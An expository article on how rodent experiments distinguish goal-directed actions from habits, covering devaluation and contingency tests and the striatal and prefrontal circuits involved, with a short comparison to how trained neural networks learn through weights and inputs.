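# Habit and Goal Circuits in the Brain Compared with Single Trained Networks

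## How goal-directed actions and habits are told apart

Psychologists who study learning divide voluntary behavior into goal-directed actions and habits. An animal chooses a goal-directed action because of the outcome it expects and what that outcome is worth to it now. A familiar situation triggers a habit, regardless of what the outcome is now worth. Experiments in rats and mice suggest that the two depend on partly separate circuits between the cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The inner part of the upper striatum (the dorsomedial striatum) appears to support goal-directed action, and the outer part (the dorsolateral striatum) appears to support habits. A deep neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, has no such division built in. Training produces one set of numbers, which the network uses for everything it does. Whether either term applies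 to anything inside such a network depends first on how animal researchers use the terms, which they base on a few behavioral tests.

After some sessions in a chamber with a lever that delivers sucrose, a hungry rat presses the lever briskly. It may have learned that pressing brings sucrose, and press because it wants sucrose. Or each reward may have strengthened a connection between the chamber and the movement of pressing, so that the chamber now triggers the movement and the rat no longer takes the sucrose into account. Learning theorists call what the rat has learned in the first case a response-outcome association, and in the second a stimulus-response association.

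Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace the dispute between goal-directed and stimulus-response explanations of behavior to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who opposed the stimulus-response theories that dominated the first half of the twentieth century. Tolman pointed to rats that had wandered through a maze without any reward and later, once there was food to find, learned the route faster than rats new to the maze. Mazes make it hard to control what a moving animal sees, so later researchers turned to levers and to a stricter definition of goal-directed action. Dolan and Dayan count an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and if the animal desires the outcome at the moment of choice. Researchers can test the first criterion by changing whether the action produces the outcome, and the second by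 changing what the outcome is worth.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal performs a trained action less once the reward has lost its value. A rat first learns to press a lever for sucrose. The experimenter then devalues the sucrose away from the lever and tests, without giving rewards, whether the rat presses less.

One way to devalue a food is to pair it with illness. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, let rats eat one food for 15 minutes and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On alternate days the rats got a different food and a harmless saline injection. The researchers ran five of these two-day cycles, the last four in the pressing chamber with the levers withdrawn, so the rats never felt the nausea with a lever present. The other way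 is to let the animal eat its fill. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, gave mice 45 minutes of free access to the flavor of Ensure, a sweet nutritional drink, that they had been earning with the lever. On another day the mice filled up on a flavor they had never worked for. Full mice press less for anything, so the researchers could use this second day to measure how much of the drop came from fullness alone.

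Then the rat goes back to the lever, and pressing brings nothing. If the lever still delivered sucrose, the rat would taste something that now disgusts it and press less, even if it had never learned what the lever was for, because an unpleasant taste straight after a movement is enough to discourage the movement. With no sucrose in the test, the illness can affect pressing only through the rat's earlier learning that this lever brings that food. A rat that has learned this and now dislikes the food should press less from the start, while a rat whose pressing is a habit should carry on. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) points out that the rat with the habit would still reject the pellet if offered it.

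Pressing fades without reward, so experimenters keep the test short, often ten minutes, and compare it with a control condition that is also unrewarded. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press for one food and also gave them another food that arrived regardless of pressing. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the earned food and the others to the free food, so both groups had been ill after eating something familiar. In both of the paper's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in the unrewarded test. When the rats later worked for food again, the two aversions proved about equally strong, so a stronger dislike in one group could not explain the difference. A theory in which reward only strengthens the movement cannot explain this result.

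Careful experiments check that devaluation has worked, because it can fail without anyone noticing. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats ate grain or sucrose pellets for an hour, then took a ten-minute unrewarded test with two actions available. They then had free access to both foods, to check whether they had gone off the one they had just eaten. Even reducing an animal's hunger can fail to change how it values a food. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on unrewarded lever pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they were not deprived of food. The rats apparently had to eat the pellets when less hungry to learn what they were worth in that state.

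### Putting a number on sensitivity

Animals differ a great deal in how fast they press, so researchers usually turn the two test scores into a ratio. Manusky and colleagues use

devaluation index = devalued presses / (devalued presses + valued presses).

An animal that stops pressing altogether for the devalued reward scores 0, and one that presses equally in both conditions scores 0.5. A rat that presses 20 times in the devalued test and 60 times in the valued one has an index of 20/(20 + 60) = 0.25, so it is classed as sensitive to devaluation. A rat that presses 48 and 52 times has an index of 48/100 = 0.48, so it is classed as insensitive.

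The formula gives no cutoff for classifying those two rats. If presses were independent coin tosses, an index based on 100 presses would vary by about 0.05 either way, so 0.48 is well within chance variation and 0.25, from 80 presses, is far outside it. But rats press in bouts, so the real variation is larger, which is why experimenters compare groups of animals instead of judging one rat by its score. They then usually infer habit from a failure to find a difference. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues object in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that small animal studies often miss differences that exist. They add that the choice of time window can bias the result, because the gap between valued and devalued pressing tends to be widest early in the test and to shrink as the rats give up.

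Papers also differ in the scale they use. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* uses the index (valued − devalued) / (valued + devalued), which equals one minus twice the index above. The sensitive rat scores 0.5 on this scale and the insensitive rat 0.04. A score of 0.5 therefore means a strong effect on this scale but no effect on the earlier one.

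### Changing whether the action produces the outcome

Contingency degradation removes the reason to press for sucrose without making the sucrose less attractive. The experimenter trains the rat as before, then delivers sucrose whether or not the rat presses, and tests whether pressing declines. One standard measure of the contingency is the probability of sucrose given a press minus the probability given no press. If a press in any given second brings sucrose with probability 0.05 and doing nothing brings none, the difference is 0.05. Adding free sucrose with probability 0.05 in every second without a press reduces the difference to zero, although a press is still as likely to bring sucrose as before. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports the usual finding that the animal becomes less likely to perform the action. The animal must therefore have kept track of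 whether pressing made a difference, because it would have kept pressing if it had relied only on its history of reward after pressing.

Degradation and devaluation tests can give different results, so it is useful to run both on the same animals. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats learned two actions, one on a lever and one on a tilting device. After one outcome was devalued, they took an unrewarded choice test. They were then retrained, went through a selective degradation procedure, and took the same choice test again.

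An omission test goes further and makes the difference between the two probabilities negative. Manusky and colleagues delivered Ensure automatically every 20 seconds for an hour, but each lever press restarted the 20-second wait, so a mouse got the most Ensure by not pressing. The next day they measured pressing for ten minutes without any rewards. Mice with long training pressed more than mice with short training in both sessions, and in the first session this lost them rewards. This is weaker evidence of habit than a devaluation result, because a mouse that has learned over many days that pressing produces food may need more than an hour of contrary experience to change its expectation. Until then, it will keep pressing to get food, which is goal-directed.

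### How training makes an action insensitive

The length of training and the way lever presses are rewarded both affect how likely insensitivity is. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with moderate training on a ratio schedule, which gives a reward after a certain number of presses, pressed less after devaluation, while rats with extensive training pressed as often as control animals. Watson and colleagues, who describe the experiment, add that others have had difficulty replicating the effect on ratio schedules.

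Habits form more easily on interval schedules, where a reward becomes available after a variable delay and the first press after that delay collects it. Manusky and colleagues trained all their mice on the same schedule, with delays averaging 30 seconds, and varied only the length of training. Mice with two days on the schedule pressed less on the day the reward was devalued than on the day it was not. Mice with seven days showed no difference.

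Dickinson explains the schedule's effect by the correlation between how fast an animal presses and how often it is rewarded. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in 20 on average, a rat that goes from 20 presses a minute to 40 doubles its rewards from one a minute to two. On an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, a rat making 20 randomly spaced presses a minute takes about 3 seconds after the interval ends to press again, so it collects a reward every 33 seconds. At 40 presses a minute it collects one every 31.5 seconds. Doubling its pressing rate brings only about 5 percent more rewards, so the rat has little chance to notice that its pressing makes any difference. On this account, long training has a similar effect because a practiced rat presses at a steady rate and so gets no variation to learn from. Bouton calls the idea dominant in the field but notes that surprisingly few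 experiments have tested whether it explains the habits that come with practice.

In Bouton's laboratory, rats that simply pressed a lever in a chamber could form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses. Roughly half of those tones brought no pellet. When the experimenters ensured that rats could earn at least one pellet during every tone, a habit did develop. Bouton interprets this to mean that animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward becomes predictable, and that the action then becomes a habit.

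Hu and colleagues found that the pace and the amount of reward interact. Their rats had 15 sessions with two levers that appeared one at a time, each delivering a different food. Pressing was insensitive to devaluation when delays averaged 15 seconds and rats earned about 1,400 rewards in all, but sensitive with 90-second delays and about 470 rewards. When the researchers swapped the totals, both groups were sensitive, so neither short delays nor a large number of rewards was enough on its own to make pressing insensitive. Rats with more than one action to perform tend to stay goal-directed anyway, which makes the insensitive group somewhat unusual. Extended training is even less reliable at producing habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts.

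Practice alone does not show whether an action is a habit. A rat that has pressed a lever a thousand times for pellets may still press because it wants them, so finding out requires a test.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as the pixels of an image or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. The next layer takes these activations as its input, and the process repeats until the last layer produces the output. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's output with a target, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this over an enormous number of examples. After training,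 the weights ordinarily stay the same, while the network computes new activations for each input.

A trained network's behavior can be changed through its input or its weights. For example, a single unit with weights 0.8 and −0.5 that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative, gives 0.3 for the inputs 1 and 1. Changing the second input to 0 raises the output to 0.8, and so does keeping both inputs at 1 and changing the second weight to 0. The change of input lasts only as long as that input does, whereas the change of weight affects every later calculation in which the second input is not zero. Researchers speak of in-context learning when a network adapts to information in its current input while its weights stay fixed, and of in-weight learning when it adapts through changes to the weights. The two kinds of change can't be separated as cleanly in a rat, because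 the connections in its brain can go on changing during the test itself.

### Behavioral profile and mechanism

The devaluation test was designed for animals whose internal processes the experimenter could not observe, and its result describes only their responses. A behavioral profile is the pattern of responses a system gives across a set of tests, whatever produces it. A mechanism is the set of internal parts and operations that produces the responses. "Insensitive to devaluation" describes a behavioral profile, while "driven by a stimulus-response association" is a claim about mechanism. Insensitivity does not establish such an association, because an animal that is confused or has not yet learned the task can also fail to respond to devaluation. Watson and colleagues concede that the evidence for stimulus-response associations is mostly indirect.

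Watson and colleagues also discuss an objection from the psychologist Jan De Houwer. Regular cinema-goers will eat stale popcorn if they get it in a cinema, which health psychologists count as a classic demonstration of habit. De Houwer argues that these people may believe popcorn, stale or not, completes an evening at the cinema, and so be pursuing a goal that the experimenter never devalued. Watson and colleagues do not accept that all behavior is goal-directed in this way, and they cite the driver who sets off to see a friend on a weekend and ends up at work. But the popcorn finding does not show which explanation is right, because both predict that people will eat it.

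The less hungry rats in the experiment by Dickinson and colleagues raise the same difficulty. They kept pressing the lever at the old rate, as they would out of habit. But a rat that expected pellets, and still valued them as much as when it was hungrier, would have done the same. The experimenters had to let rats eat the pellets while less hungry to show that pressing could change with the value of the food. There are likewise two possible explanations when a network keeps giving its old answer after its input has changed. It may have no internal estimate of what the answer leads to, or it may have one that the new information did not change.

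## Brain circuits that goal-directed action depends on

A devaluation test cannot show what produces an animal's lever pressing, but an experimenter can damage or silence part of the brain and see whether the result changes. If a rat without one area still learns to press and still loses its appetite for a food after filling up on it, yet keeps pressing for that food, its sensitivity to devaluation must have depended on that area or on signals passing through it. Such experiments point to a loop from the front of the cortex to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum and back.

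### From cortex to striatum and back

The loop starts in the prelimbic cortex, an area on the inner surface of the rat's frontal lobe. Many of its neurons send excitatory fibers to the posterior dorsomedial striatum, some on the same side of the brain and some on the opposite side. Other frontal areas also send fibers to the dorsomedial striatum. The review *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* gives the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, as an example.

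The striatum consists mainly of spiny projection neurons, which are inhibitory: when they fire, they make other neurons less likely to fire (*Bad habits–good goals?*). *Striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons differentially control the encoding and updating* (Peak, Chieng and colleagues, 2020) describes two routes by which their signals leave the striatum. The direct pathway runs straight to the substantia nigra pars reticulata, an output region deep in the brain. Neurons there fire steadily and inhibit the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. When direct-pathway neurons fire, they inhibit the substantia nigra neurons, so the thalamus can excite the cortex, completing the loop.

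The indirect pathway also reaches the substantia nigra, but it first passes through the external globus pallidus and the subthalamic nucleus. Its neurons inhibit the external globus pallidus, which normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus. The subthalamic nucleus then fires more and excites the substantia nigra, so the substantia nigra inhibits the thalamus more. In this textbook account, the direct pathway promotes movement and the indirect pathway suppresses it, but more recent recordings suggest that the two often work together.

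### Damaging and silencing the dorsomedial striatum

In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, Yin, Ostlund and colleagues (2005) reported three experiments on rats trained to press two levers for two different foods. In the first, before training, eight rats received lesions in the front part of the dorsomedial striatum, ten received lesions in the rear part, and eight had sham surgery, which leaves the tissue intact. After training, each rat spent an hour eating one of the two foods and then had five minutes with both levers and no rewards. The sham rats and those with front lesions pressed less on the lever that had brought the food they had just eaten, but the rats with rear lesions did not.

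Using two levers makes this a stricter test than using one, because fullness, tiredness or clumsiness would slow a rat on both levers, whereas preferring one lever requires the rat to know which lever brings which food. The results from rats with damage at the front also rule out the possibility that damage anywhere in this part of the striatum would have the same effect. Rats with damage at the rear were also insensitive to contingency degradation, so their impairment was not limited to responding to changes in the value of food.

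The lesions in this experiment came before training, so the rats might have failed to learn what each lever produced, or learned it but been unable to use it. The second experiment, with 30 rats, compared lesions made before training with lesions made after it. Both reduced sensitivity to devaluation and to degradation about equally. Rats with the later lesions had learned with an intact brain, so the posterior dorsomedial striatum must be necessary for using the knowledge as well as for acquiring it. The experiment cannot show whether the lesions destroyed a memory stored there or cut the route by which the rats used a memory stored elsewhere.

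Another drawback of permanent damage is that the brain has days or weeks to adjust before the test, so the result may reflect the adjustment. In the third experiment, 16 rats instead received muscimol, a drug that silences tissue for a few hours by activating the receptors through which neurons inhibit one another. After the rats had learned, silencing the posterior dorsomedial striatum again abolished their sensitivity to devaluation and degradation. The drug wears off and leaves the neurons alive, so the loss did not depend on dead tissue or slow reorganization.

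A rat that could no longer tell the levers or the foods apart would also press both levers alike. Yin and colleagues checked for this and found that rats under muscimol could still distinguish the levers and the foods. The rats had lost the ability to choose between the levers based on the food each would deliver.

The lower response rates of the rats with posterior lesions are harder to dismiss. A rat that presses twice a minute cannot press much less, and a small difference between two low rates is easy to miss, so the slowing might have hidden a remaining preference. Yin and colleagues' data alone do not show whether it did, but a later experiment that cut the connection from the prelimbic cortex offers a useful comparison.

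### Blocking learning while leaving the tissue alive

In the same year, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine studied the learning itself in *Blockade of NMDA receptors in the dorsomedial striatum prevents action–outcome learning in instrumental conditioning*. NMDA receptors let a current into a neuron only when another neuron signals to it while it is already active. That current starts the chemical changes that strengthen the connection between the two. The drug APV blocks these receptors, preventing most of the strengthening but leaving much of the ordinary signaling between neurons intact.

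The rats first learned to press two levers for the same sucrose solution. They then had a single 30-minute session in which one lever brought food pellets and the other brought fruit punch. Just before that session, some rats received APV in the posterior dorsomedial striatum and others received a harmless fluid. The next day the rats filled up on pellets or punch, then chose between the levers, with neither delivering a reward. Only the rats given the harmless fluid pressed less on the lever that had brought the food they had just had. All the rats could press, so the drug had prevented the others from learning which lever brought which food.

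APV made no difference when given after learning and before the test, or when given in the dorsolateral striatum before the critical session. Together with the muscimol result, this shows that neurons in the posterior dorsomedial striatum must be active when the rat chooses, but NMDA receptors there are needed only while the rat is learning.

### Cutting the connection from the prelimbic cortex

Damage to the prelimbic cortex before training also makes rats insensitive to devaluation. But the prelimbic cortex and the posterior dorsomedial striatum could each be necessary while sending their signals along separate routes. Hart, Bradfield and Balleine tested whether the two areas work together by leaving rats with a working copy of each but no connection between them (*Prefrontal Corticostriatal Disconnection Blocks the Acquisition of Goal-Directed Action*).

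Each half of the brain has a prelimbic cortex and a posterior dorsomedial striatum. Destroying the prelimbic cortex on the left and the striatal area on the right leaves one of each, on opposite sides. These can still communicate through fibers that cross the corpus callosum, the band of tissue joining the two halves, so the researchers also had to cut its front part. They first injected the striatum of nine rats with a dye that travels backward along fibers to the neurons they come from. In rats with this cut, almost no prelimbic neurons on the opposite side took up the dye, while the connection within each side looked normal.

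The main experiment compared four groups that all received the same 11 days of training on two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sucrose.

| Damage | Connection left between prelimbic cortex and striatum | Rats | Pressed less for the devalued food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus callosum only | Within both sides | 8 | Yes |
| Corpus callosum, plus both areas on the same side | Within the other side | 8 | Yes |
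| The two areas on opposite sides | Across the corpus callosum | 7 | Yes |
| The two areas on opposite sides, plus corpus callosum | None | 7 | No |

The last two groups had the same damage to the prelimbic cortex and the striatum and differed only in whether the corpus callosum was intact. The rats whose corpus callosum was cut pressed the two levers at rates that did not differ reliably. Hart and colleagues then retested all the rats after feeding them one food until they were full, this time with both levers delivering food as in training. Every group now preferred the lever for the other food. The disconnected rats could evidently tell the levers and foods apart and wanted the food they had eaten less. They failed only when they had to remember which lever delivered that food.

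The disconnected rats also pressed less overall, although not significantly so, and comparison with the other groups helps with the problem in Yin and colleagues' data. Rats with both areas damaged on the same side pressed slowly too, about 4.5 times a minute in the unrewarded test, but still showed the devaluation effect, so rats that press slowly can be sensitive to devaluation. Hart and colleagues also looked at the four disconnected rats that pressed fastest. These rats averaged 5.4 presses a minute on the valued lever and 4.2 on the devalued one, not a significant difference. Their devaluation index was about 0.44, slightly on the sensitive side, and four rats are too few to show that no sensitivity remained.

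Another reason for caution is that the researchers excluded many rats because one or more of the three lesions had missed its target. The paper's counts of 43 rats at the start, 26 excluded and 30 analyzed also do not add up. Five of the excluded rats were meant for the fully disconnected group but had only one lesion misplaced or incomplete. All five pressed more for the food they still wanted, which fits the idea that the deficit appears only when every route is cut.

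Hart and colleagues then asked when the rats need the connection. They destroyed the prelimbic cortex on one side, cut the corpus callosum, and infused APV into the striatum on the other side before two training sessions in which the levers brought new foods. The drug had worn off by the time of the test, so the connection worked again, but the rats still pressed both levers alike. Rats that received APV on the same side as the prelimbic lesion, where the striatum had already lost its input, remained sensitive. The analysis excluded 46 of the 78 rats because their lesions or infusions were misplaced.

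Earlier lesion studies discussed by Hart and colleagues found that rats need the prelimbic cortex to learn goal-directed actions but not to perform them, whereas the posterior dorsomedial striatum matters at both stages. Hart and colleagues suggest that signals from the prelimbic cortex help the striatum form the link between an action and its outcome, which the striatum then stores. Measurements of a chemical marker of learning support the first part of this idea. In rats trained to press for food, the marker was less common in the half of the striatum without prelimbic input than in the other half. Rats that received food at matching intervals regardless of what they did showed no such difference. The analysis included only four trained rats and six comparison rats.

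The connection could still be indirect. The lesions would also have interrupted any signals passing from the prelimbic cortex to the striatum through a third area, such as the basolateral amygdala, which helps assign value to food. Hart and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment that counts against this route. Lesions of the prelimbic cortex or of the basolateral amygdala disrupted goal-directed responding, but disconnecting the two areas did not. They still call for experiments that target the direct fibers alone.

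According to Hart and colleagues, the basolateral amygdala supplies the loop with the value of the food, and rats need its connection to the posterior dorsomedial striatum for both learning and choice. The medial orbitofrontal cortex helps a rat recall an outcome that is not in front of it, as the rat must do in an unrewarded test. Damage outside the prelimbic cortex and dorsomedial striatum can therefore also make a rat insensitive to devaluation.

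### Direct and indirect pathway neurons

Lesions and muscimol affect every neuron in a region, including both kinds of spiny projection neuron. Peak and colleagues targeted each kind separately, based on where its fibers go. They injected one virus into the substantia nigra or the globus pallidus, and it traveled back along the fibers to the striatum. They injected a second virus into the posterior dorsomedial striatum, where it worked only in neurons that the first had reached. These neurons then made an artificial receptor, and a drug that acts on this receptor made them fire less until the drug wore off.

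The rats again trained on familiar levers, which now delivered two new foods. Rats given the drug to quiet direct-pathway neurons on both training days pressed as much as the other rats, but they showed no devaluation effect when later tested without the drug. Neither quieting nor stimulating the indirect pathway during training caused a detectable impairment. The stimulation result makes it unlikely that quieting the direct pathway had its effect by tipping the balance toward the indirect pathway. Peak and colleagues also gave a subset of the rats a rewarded test under the drug, and these rats chose the valued food normally.

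Silencing the pathways while rats chose between levers gave a different result. Peak and colleagues fitted other rats with a light-sensitive protein that let them silence either pathway with orange light. Silencing either one in both halves of the striatum, during the first and last thirds of a 7.5-minute test, did not change how strongly the rats avoided the devalued lever. The method did affect behavior, since silencing the direct pathway on only one side shifted the rats toward the lever on that side. Peak and colleagues had expected silencing the direct pathway on both sides to abolish the devaluation effect, as lesions and drugs had done even after training. They suggest that rats can still choose with much of the direct pathway's output gone, but that learning is more easily disrupted.

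Silencing the indirect pathway did have an effect when the rules changed. Peak and colleagues had rats work in 2.5-minute blocks in which only one lever was rewarded, and the rewarded lever switched unpredictably. Rats with the indirect pathway silenced were slower to follow the switches on the first two days but caught up on the third. Rats with the direct pathway silenced adjusted easily. The indirect pathway thus seems to help rats revise what they know about their actions, a role that a single round of training and one devaluation test would not reveal.

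In the preprint *Striatal cell-type specific stability and reorganization underlying agency and habit*, Malvaez, Liang and colleagues (2025) sorted the neurons by the receptors they carry instead of by their fibers. Neurons with the dopamine receptor D1 mostly belong to the direct pathway, and neurons with the adenosine receptor A2A to the indirect one. Mice pressed a single lever for food on an interval schedule and then took the same kind of devaluation test as Manusky and colleagues' mice, with a second food to control for fullness. Quieting the D1 neurons during four training sessions made mice insensitive to devaluation in a later, drug-free test. Eight training sessions made control mice insensitive, but mice whose D1 neurons were stimulated during those sessions stayed sensitive. With six mice in each group, the devaluation index differed clearly between the groups, but the corresponding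 analysis of raw press rates did not reach significance.

Malvaez and colleagues also quieted the D1 neurons only at the test, after normal training, and found that the mice became insensitive, though the difference in the index was barely significant (p = 0.045). Peak and colleagues had found no such effect, but the two studies differ in species, number of levers and method. The drug in the mouse study acted on D1 neurons for the whole test, while Peak and colleagues' virus reached only some of the neurons that project to the substantia nigra. In their learning experiment, the virus had labeled about 40 percent as many neurons as a tracer dye did. Peak and colleagues propose that animals can still choose with a reduced direct pathway. If so, a larger reduction could explain the mouse result, but no one has tested this directly. The two papers also disagree about the indirect pathway. Malvaez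 and colleagues conclude that A2A neurons contribute to initial learning, but Peak and colleagues' rats seemed to manage this learning without them.

Malvaez and colleagues used miniature microscopes to follow the same neurons through training. About half the D1 neurons that became active before a mouse started pressing on the first day still did so after eight sessions. The A2A neurons changed much more, with only 15 percent of those active before pressing early in training still active then by the end. Among the D1 neurons active before pressing throughout training, the share that also responded when the mouse finished pressing and when it collected food rose from 11 percent to 59 percent as the mice learned, and did not rise further with overtraining. This result comes from 31 neurons in four mice. After all eight sessions these mice were insensitive to devaluation, meaning that their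 pressing no longer depended on what the food was worth, but the neurons that support goal-directed action still responded to actions and rewards.

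## Brain circuits that habits depend on

If the neurons that support goal-directed action stay responsive in overtrained mice, another part of the brain must be controlling the presses by then. The leading candidate is a loop through the dorsolateral striatum that runs parallel to the goal-directed loop.

### The loop through the dorsolateral striatum

The habit loop starts in the sensorimotor cortex, which registers touch and body position and controls movement. It sends excitatory fibers to the dorsolateral striatum, whose spiny projection neurons use the same direct and indirect pathways as those in the dorsomedial striatum. Signals then pass through the substantia nigra and thalamus back to the motor areas of the cortex. Neurons in a neighboring part of the substantia nigra supply the dorsolateral striatum with dopamine. Dopamine released after an unexpected reward appears to strengthen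 the connections from cortex to striatum that were active just before the reward. In this way, a sight or sound that regularly comes before a rewarded movement could come to trigger it.

*Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals* describes recordings in which neurons in the rat's dorsolateral striatum responded selectively to the cues of a task. Rats with lesions there also do badly at tasks in which a cue indicates which movement will bring food, such as pushing a lever when a light is on and pulling a chain when a tone sounds. Both movements bring food, so knowing what each one produces doesn't help the rat choose, and it has to connect each cue with a movement.

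These failures do not establish that the dorsolateral striatum produces habits, because a rat could also solve such a task by learning that the lever brings food only while the light is on, which is knowledge about outcomes. Dolan and Dayan cite lesion work in which control based on such knowledge seemed to depend on the posterior dorsomedial striatum, while lesions of the dorsolateral striatum improved learning in some complex tasks. They take the improvement as a hint that the two regions compete. To find out whether the dorsolateral striatum makes actions insensitive to their outcomes, experimenters had to combine lesions with devaluation.

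### Lesions made before training

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats with dorsolateral striatum lesions and rats with sham surgery to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which favor habits. After training, the researchers gave some rats from each group lithium chloride to create an aversion to sucrose and gave the rest saline. The aversion reduced sucrose consumption by a similar amount in lesioned and sham rats. The researchers then tested all the rats on the lever without delivering sucrose. The sham rats pressed about as much with the aversion as without it, as expected of a habit, but the lesioned rats with the aversion pressed less.

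Rats with lesions of the dorsolateral striatum pressed less for sucrose after it was devalued, but intact rats did not. A second experiment added rats with lesions of the dorsomedial striatum, and again only those with dorsolateral lesions pressed less after devaluation. Whether damage to the upper striatum keeps rats sensitive to the value of the sucrose therefore depends on where the damage is.

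The second experiment could not show whether dorsomedial lesions harm goal-directed control, because even the intact rats were insensitive after this training. Evidence that they do comes from experiments in which intact rats are normally still sensitive at the test, such as the two-lever experiments by Yin, Ostlund and colleagues. Together, the two sets of experiments form a double dissociation. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum abolishes sensitivity after training that normally preserves it, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum preserves sensitivity after training that normally abolishes it.

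*Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task* reports both effects in a single task. Animals in a plus-shaped maze can find food by always making the same turn, which researchers had regarded as a stimulus-response habit. Devaluation showed that the turn depended on the outcome at first but became independent of it with practice. The researchers then put botulinum toxin, which stops neurons from releasing chemical signals, into one of two parts of the striatum. The toxin had the same effect as extra practice in the dorsomedial striatum and abolished the effect of practice in the dorsolateral striatum.

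The rats in the 2004 experiment had their lesions before training began, so the lesions cannot have turned an established habit back into a goal-directed action, although some later accounts describe them that way. The experiment shows that rats without a working dorsolateral striatum do not come to press out of habit under these conditions. It leaves open whether they failed to form the habit or formed it and could not express it, an ambiguity that *Investigating habits* identifies as a general problem with lesions. The rats with lesions might also have simply learned more slowly, which would make them resemble rats with less training, and those are sensitive to devaluation anyway.

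### Removing the dopamine supply

Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005), in *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, used the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine to destroy the dopamine fibers that supply the striatum, while leaving the striatum itself in place. The rats had extended training on two tasks, in separate sessions each day. Each task paired one signal (a tone or a light) with one action (a lever press or a chain pull) and one reward (pellets or sucrose). The researchers then devalued a reward by letting the rats fill up on it.

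After extended training on both actions, the control rats' lever pressing had become insensitive to devaluation, but their chain pulling had not. Faure and colleagues conclude that whether a habit develops may depend on the kind of movement. In the rats without a normal dopamine supply, both actions remained sensitive to devaluation. Only the lever result is evidence about dopamine's role, because chain pulling had not become a habit even in the control rats.

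The toxin damaged a dopamine pathway to both the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum. The rats could still adjust to devaluation, so the loss of dopamine seems to have harmed habits more than goal-directed control. The short bursts in which dopamine neurons fire also matter for habits. *Investigating habits* cites an experiment in which animals had difficulty developing habits when their dopamine neurons lacked working NMDA receptors and so fired fewer bursts.

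In people, the counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum is the rear part of the putamen. Hernández, Redgrave and Obeso (2015), in *Habitual behavior and dopamine cell vulnerability in Parkinson disease*, note that the dopamine neurons supplying this area are the first to die in Parkinson's disease. They suggest that this explains why patients lose automatic movements such as walking and writing early on. Dolan and Dayan also describe a brain-scanning experiment in which people trained extensively on an action became insensitive to devaluation, and cues produced more activity in the right rear putamen in later sessions than in earlier ones. De Wit and colleagues' five failed attempts are a reason not to rely heavily on that experiment.

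### Prelimbic and infralimbic cortex in one experiment

The infralimbic cortex lies directly below the prelimbic cortex on the inner surface of the rat's frontal lobe. Coutureau and Killcross first compared lesions of the two areas, made before training, in a single design. In *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats* (2003), they then silenced the infralimbic cortex in rats that had already formed a habit.

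Eleven rats received prelimbic lesions, eleven infralimbic lesions and ten sham surgery. Each rat then learned to press one lever in one chamber and another lever in a different-looking chamber. Pressing one lever earned pellets and pressing the other earned sucrose solution. A rat earned about 500 rewards on the heavily trained lever and 50 on the lightly trained one. The researchers used separate chambers because rats that work for several rewards in one place tend to stay goal-directed however long they train. In the last sessions both levers followed the same ratio schedule, so the schedule just before the test could not explain a difference between them.

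For the test, each rat spent an hour eating one of the two rewards, then had 15 minutes in each chamber with no rewards. Another test followed after the rat had filled up on the other reward. Each reward thus served as the devalued food for one lever and as the control for the other. After excluding rats with misplaced or one-sided lesions, the researchers found this pattern:

| Lesion | Rats | Lightly trained lever | Heavily trained lever |
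|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 10 | Sensitive | Insensitive |
| Prelimbic cortex | 10 | Insensitive | Insensitive |
| Infralimbic cortex | 7 | Sensitive | Sensitive |

The intact rats were goal-directed on one lever and habitual on the other within the same day. Prelimbic lesions made pressing on both levers insensitive to the food's loss of value, while infralimbic lesions kept both sensitive. All groups learned at similar speeds and pressed at similar rates by the end of training, so slow learning does not explain why the infralimbic group stayed sensitive. After eating the food, all groups refused more of it and visited the food tray less. The prelimbic rats evidently knew that the food had lost its appeal but did not apply this to their lever pressing.

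The main statistical claim, that the lesion's effect on sensitivity to devaluation depended on the amount of training, only just passes the usual threshold (F(2,24) = 3.5, where about 3.4 is needed). The effect of devaluation within the infralimbic group was much clearer (F(1,6) = 19.1, p < 0.005), although it comes from only seven rats. Part of that effect arose because these rats pressed the heavily trained lever more than intact rats did when its food was still valued. Killcross and Coutureau attribute this difference to fullness, which reduces a rat's drive in general and so weakens a habit even when the food it earns has kept its value. On their account, the infralimbic rats pressed more because they still wanted that particular food.

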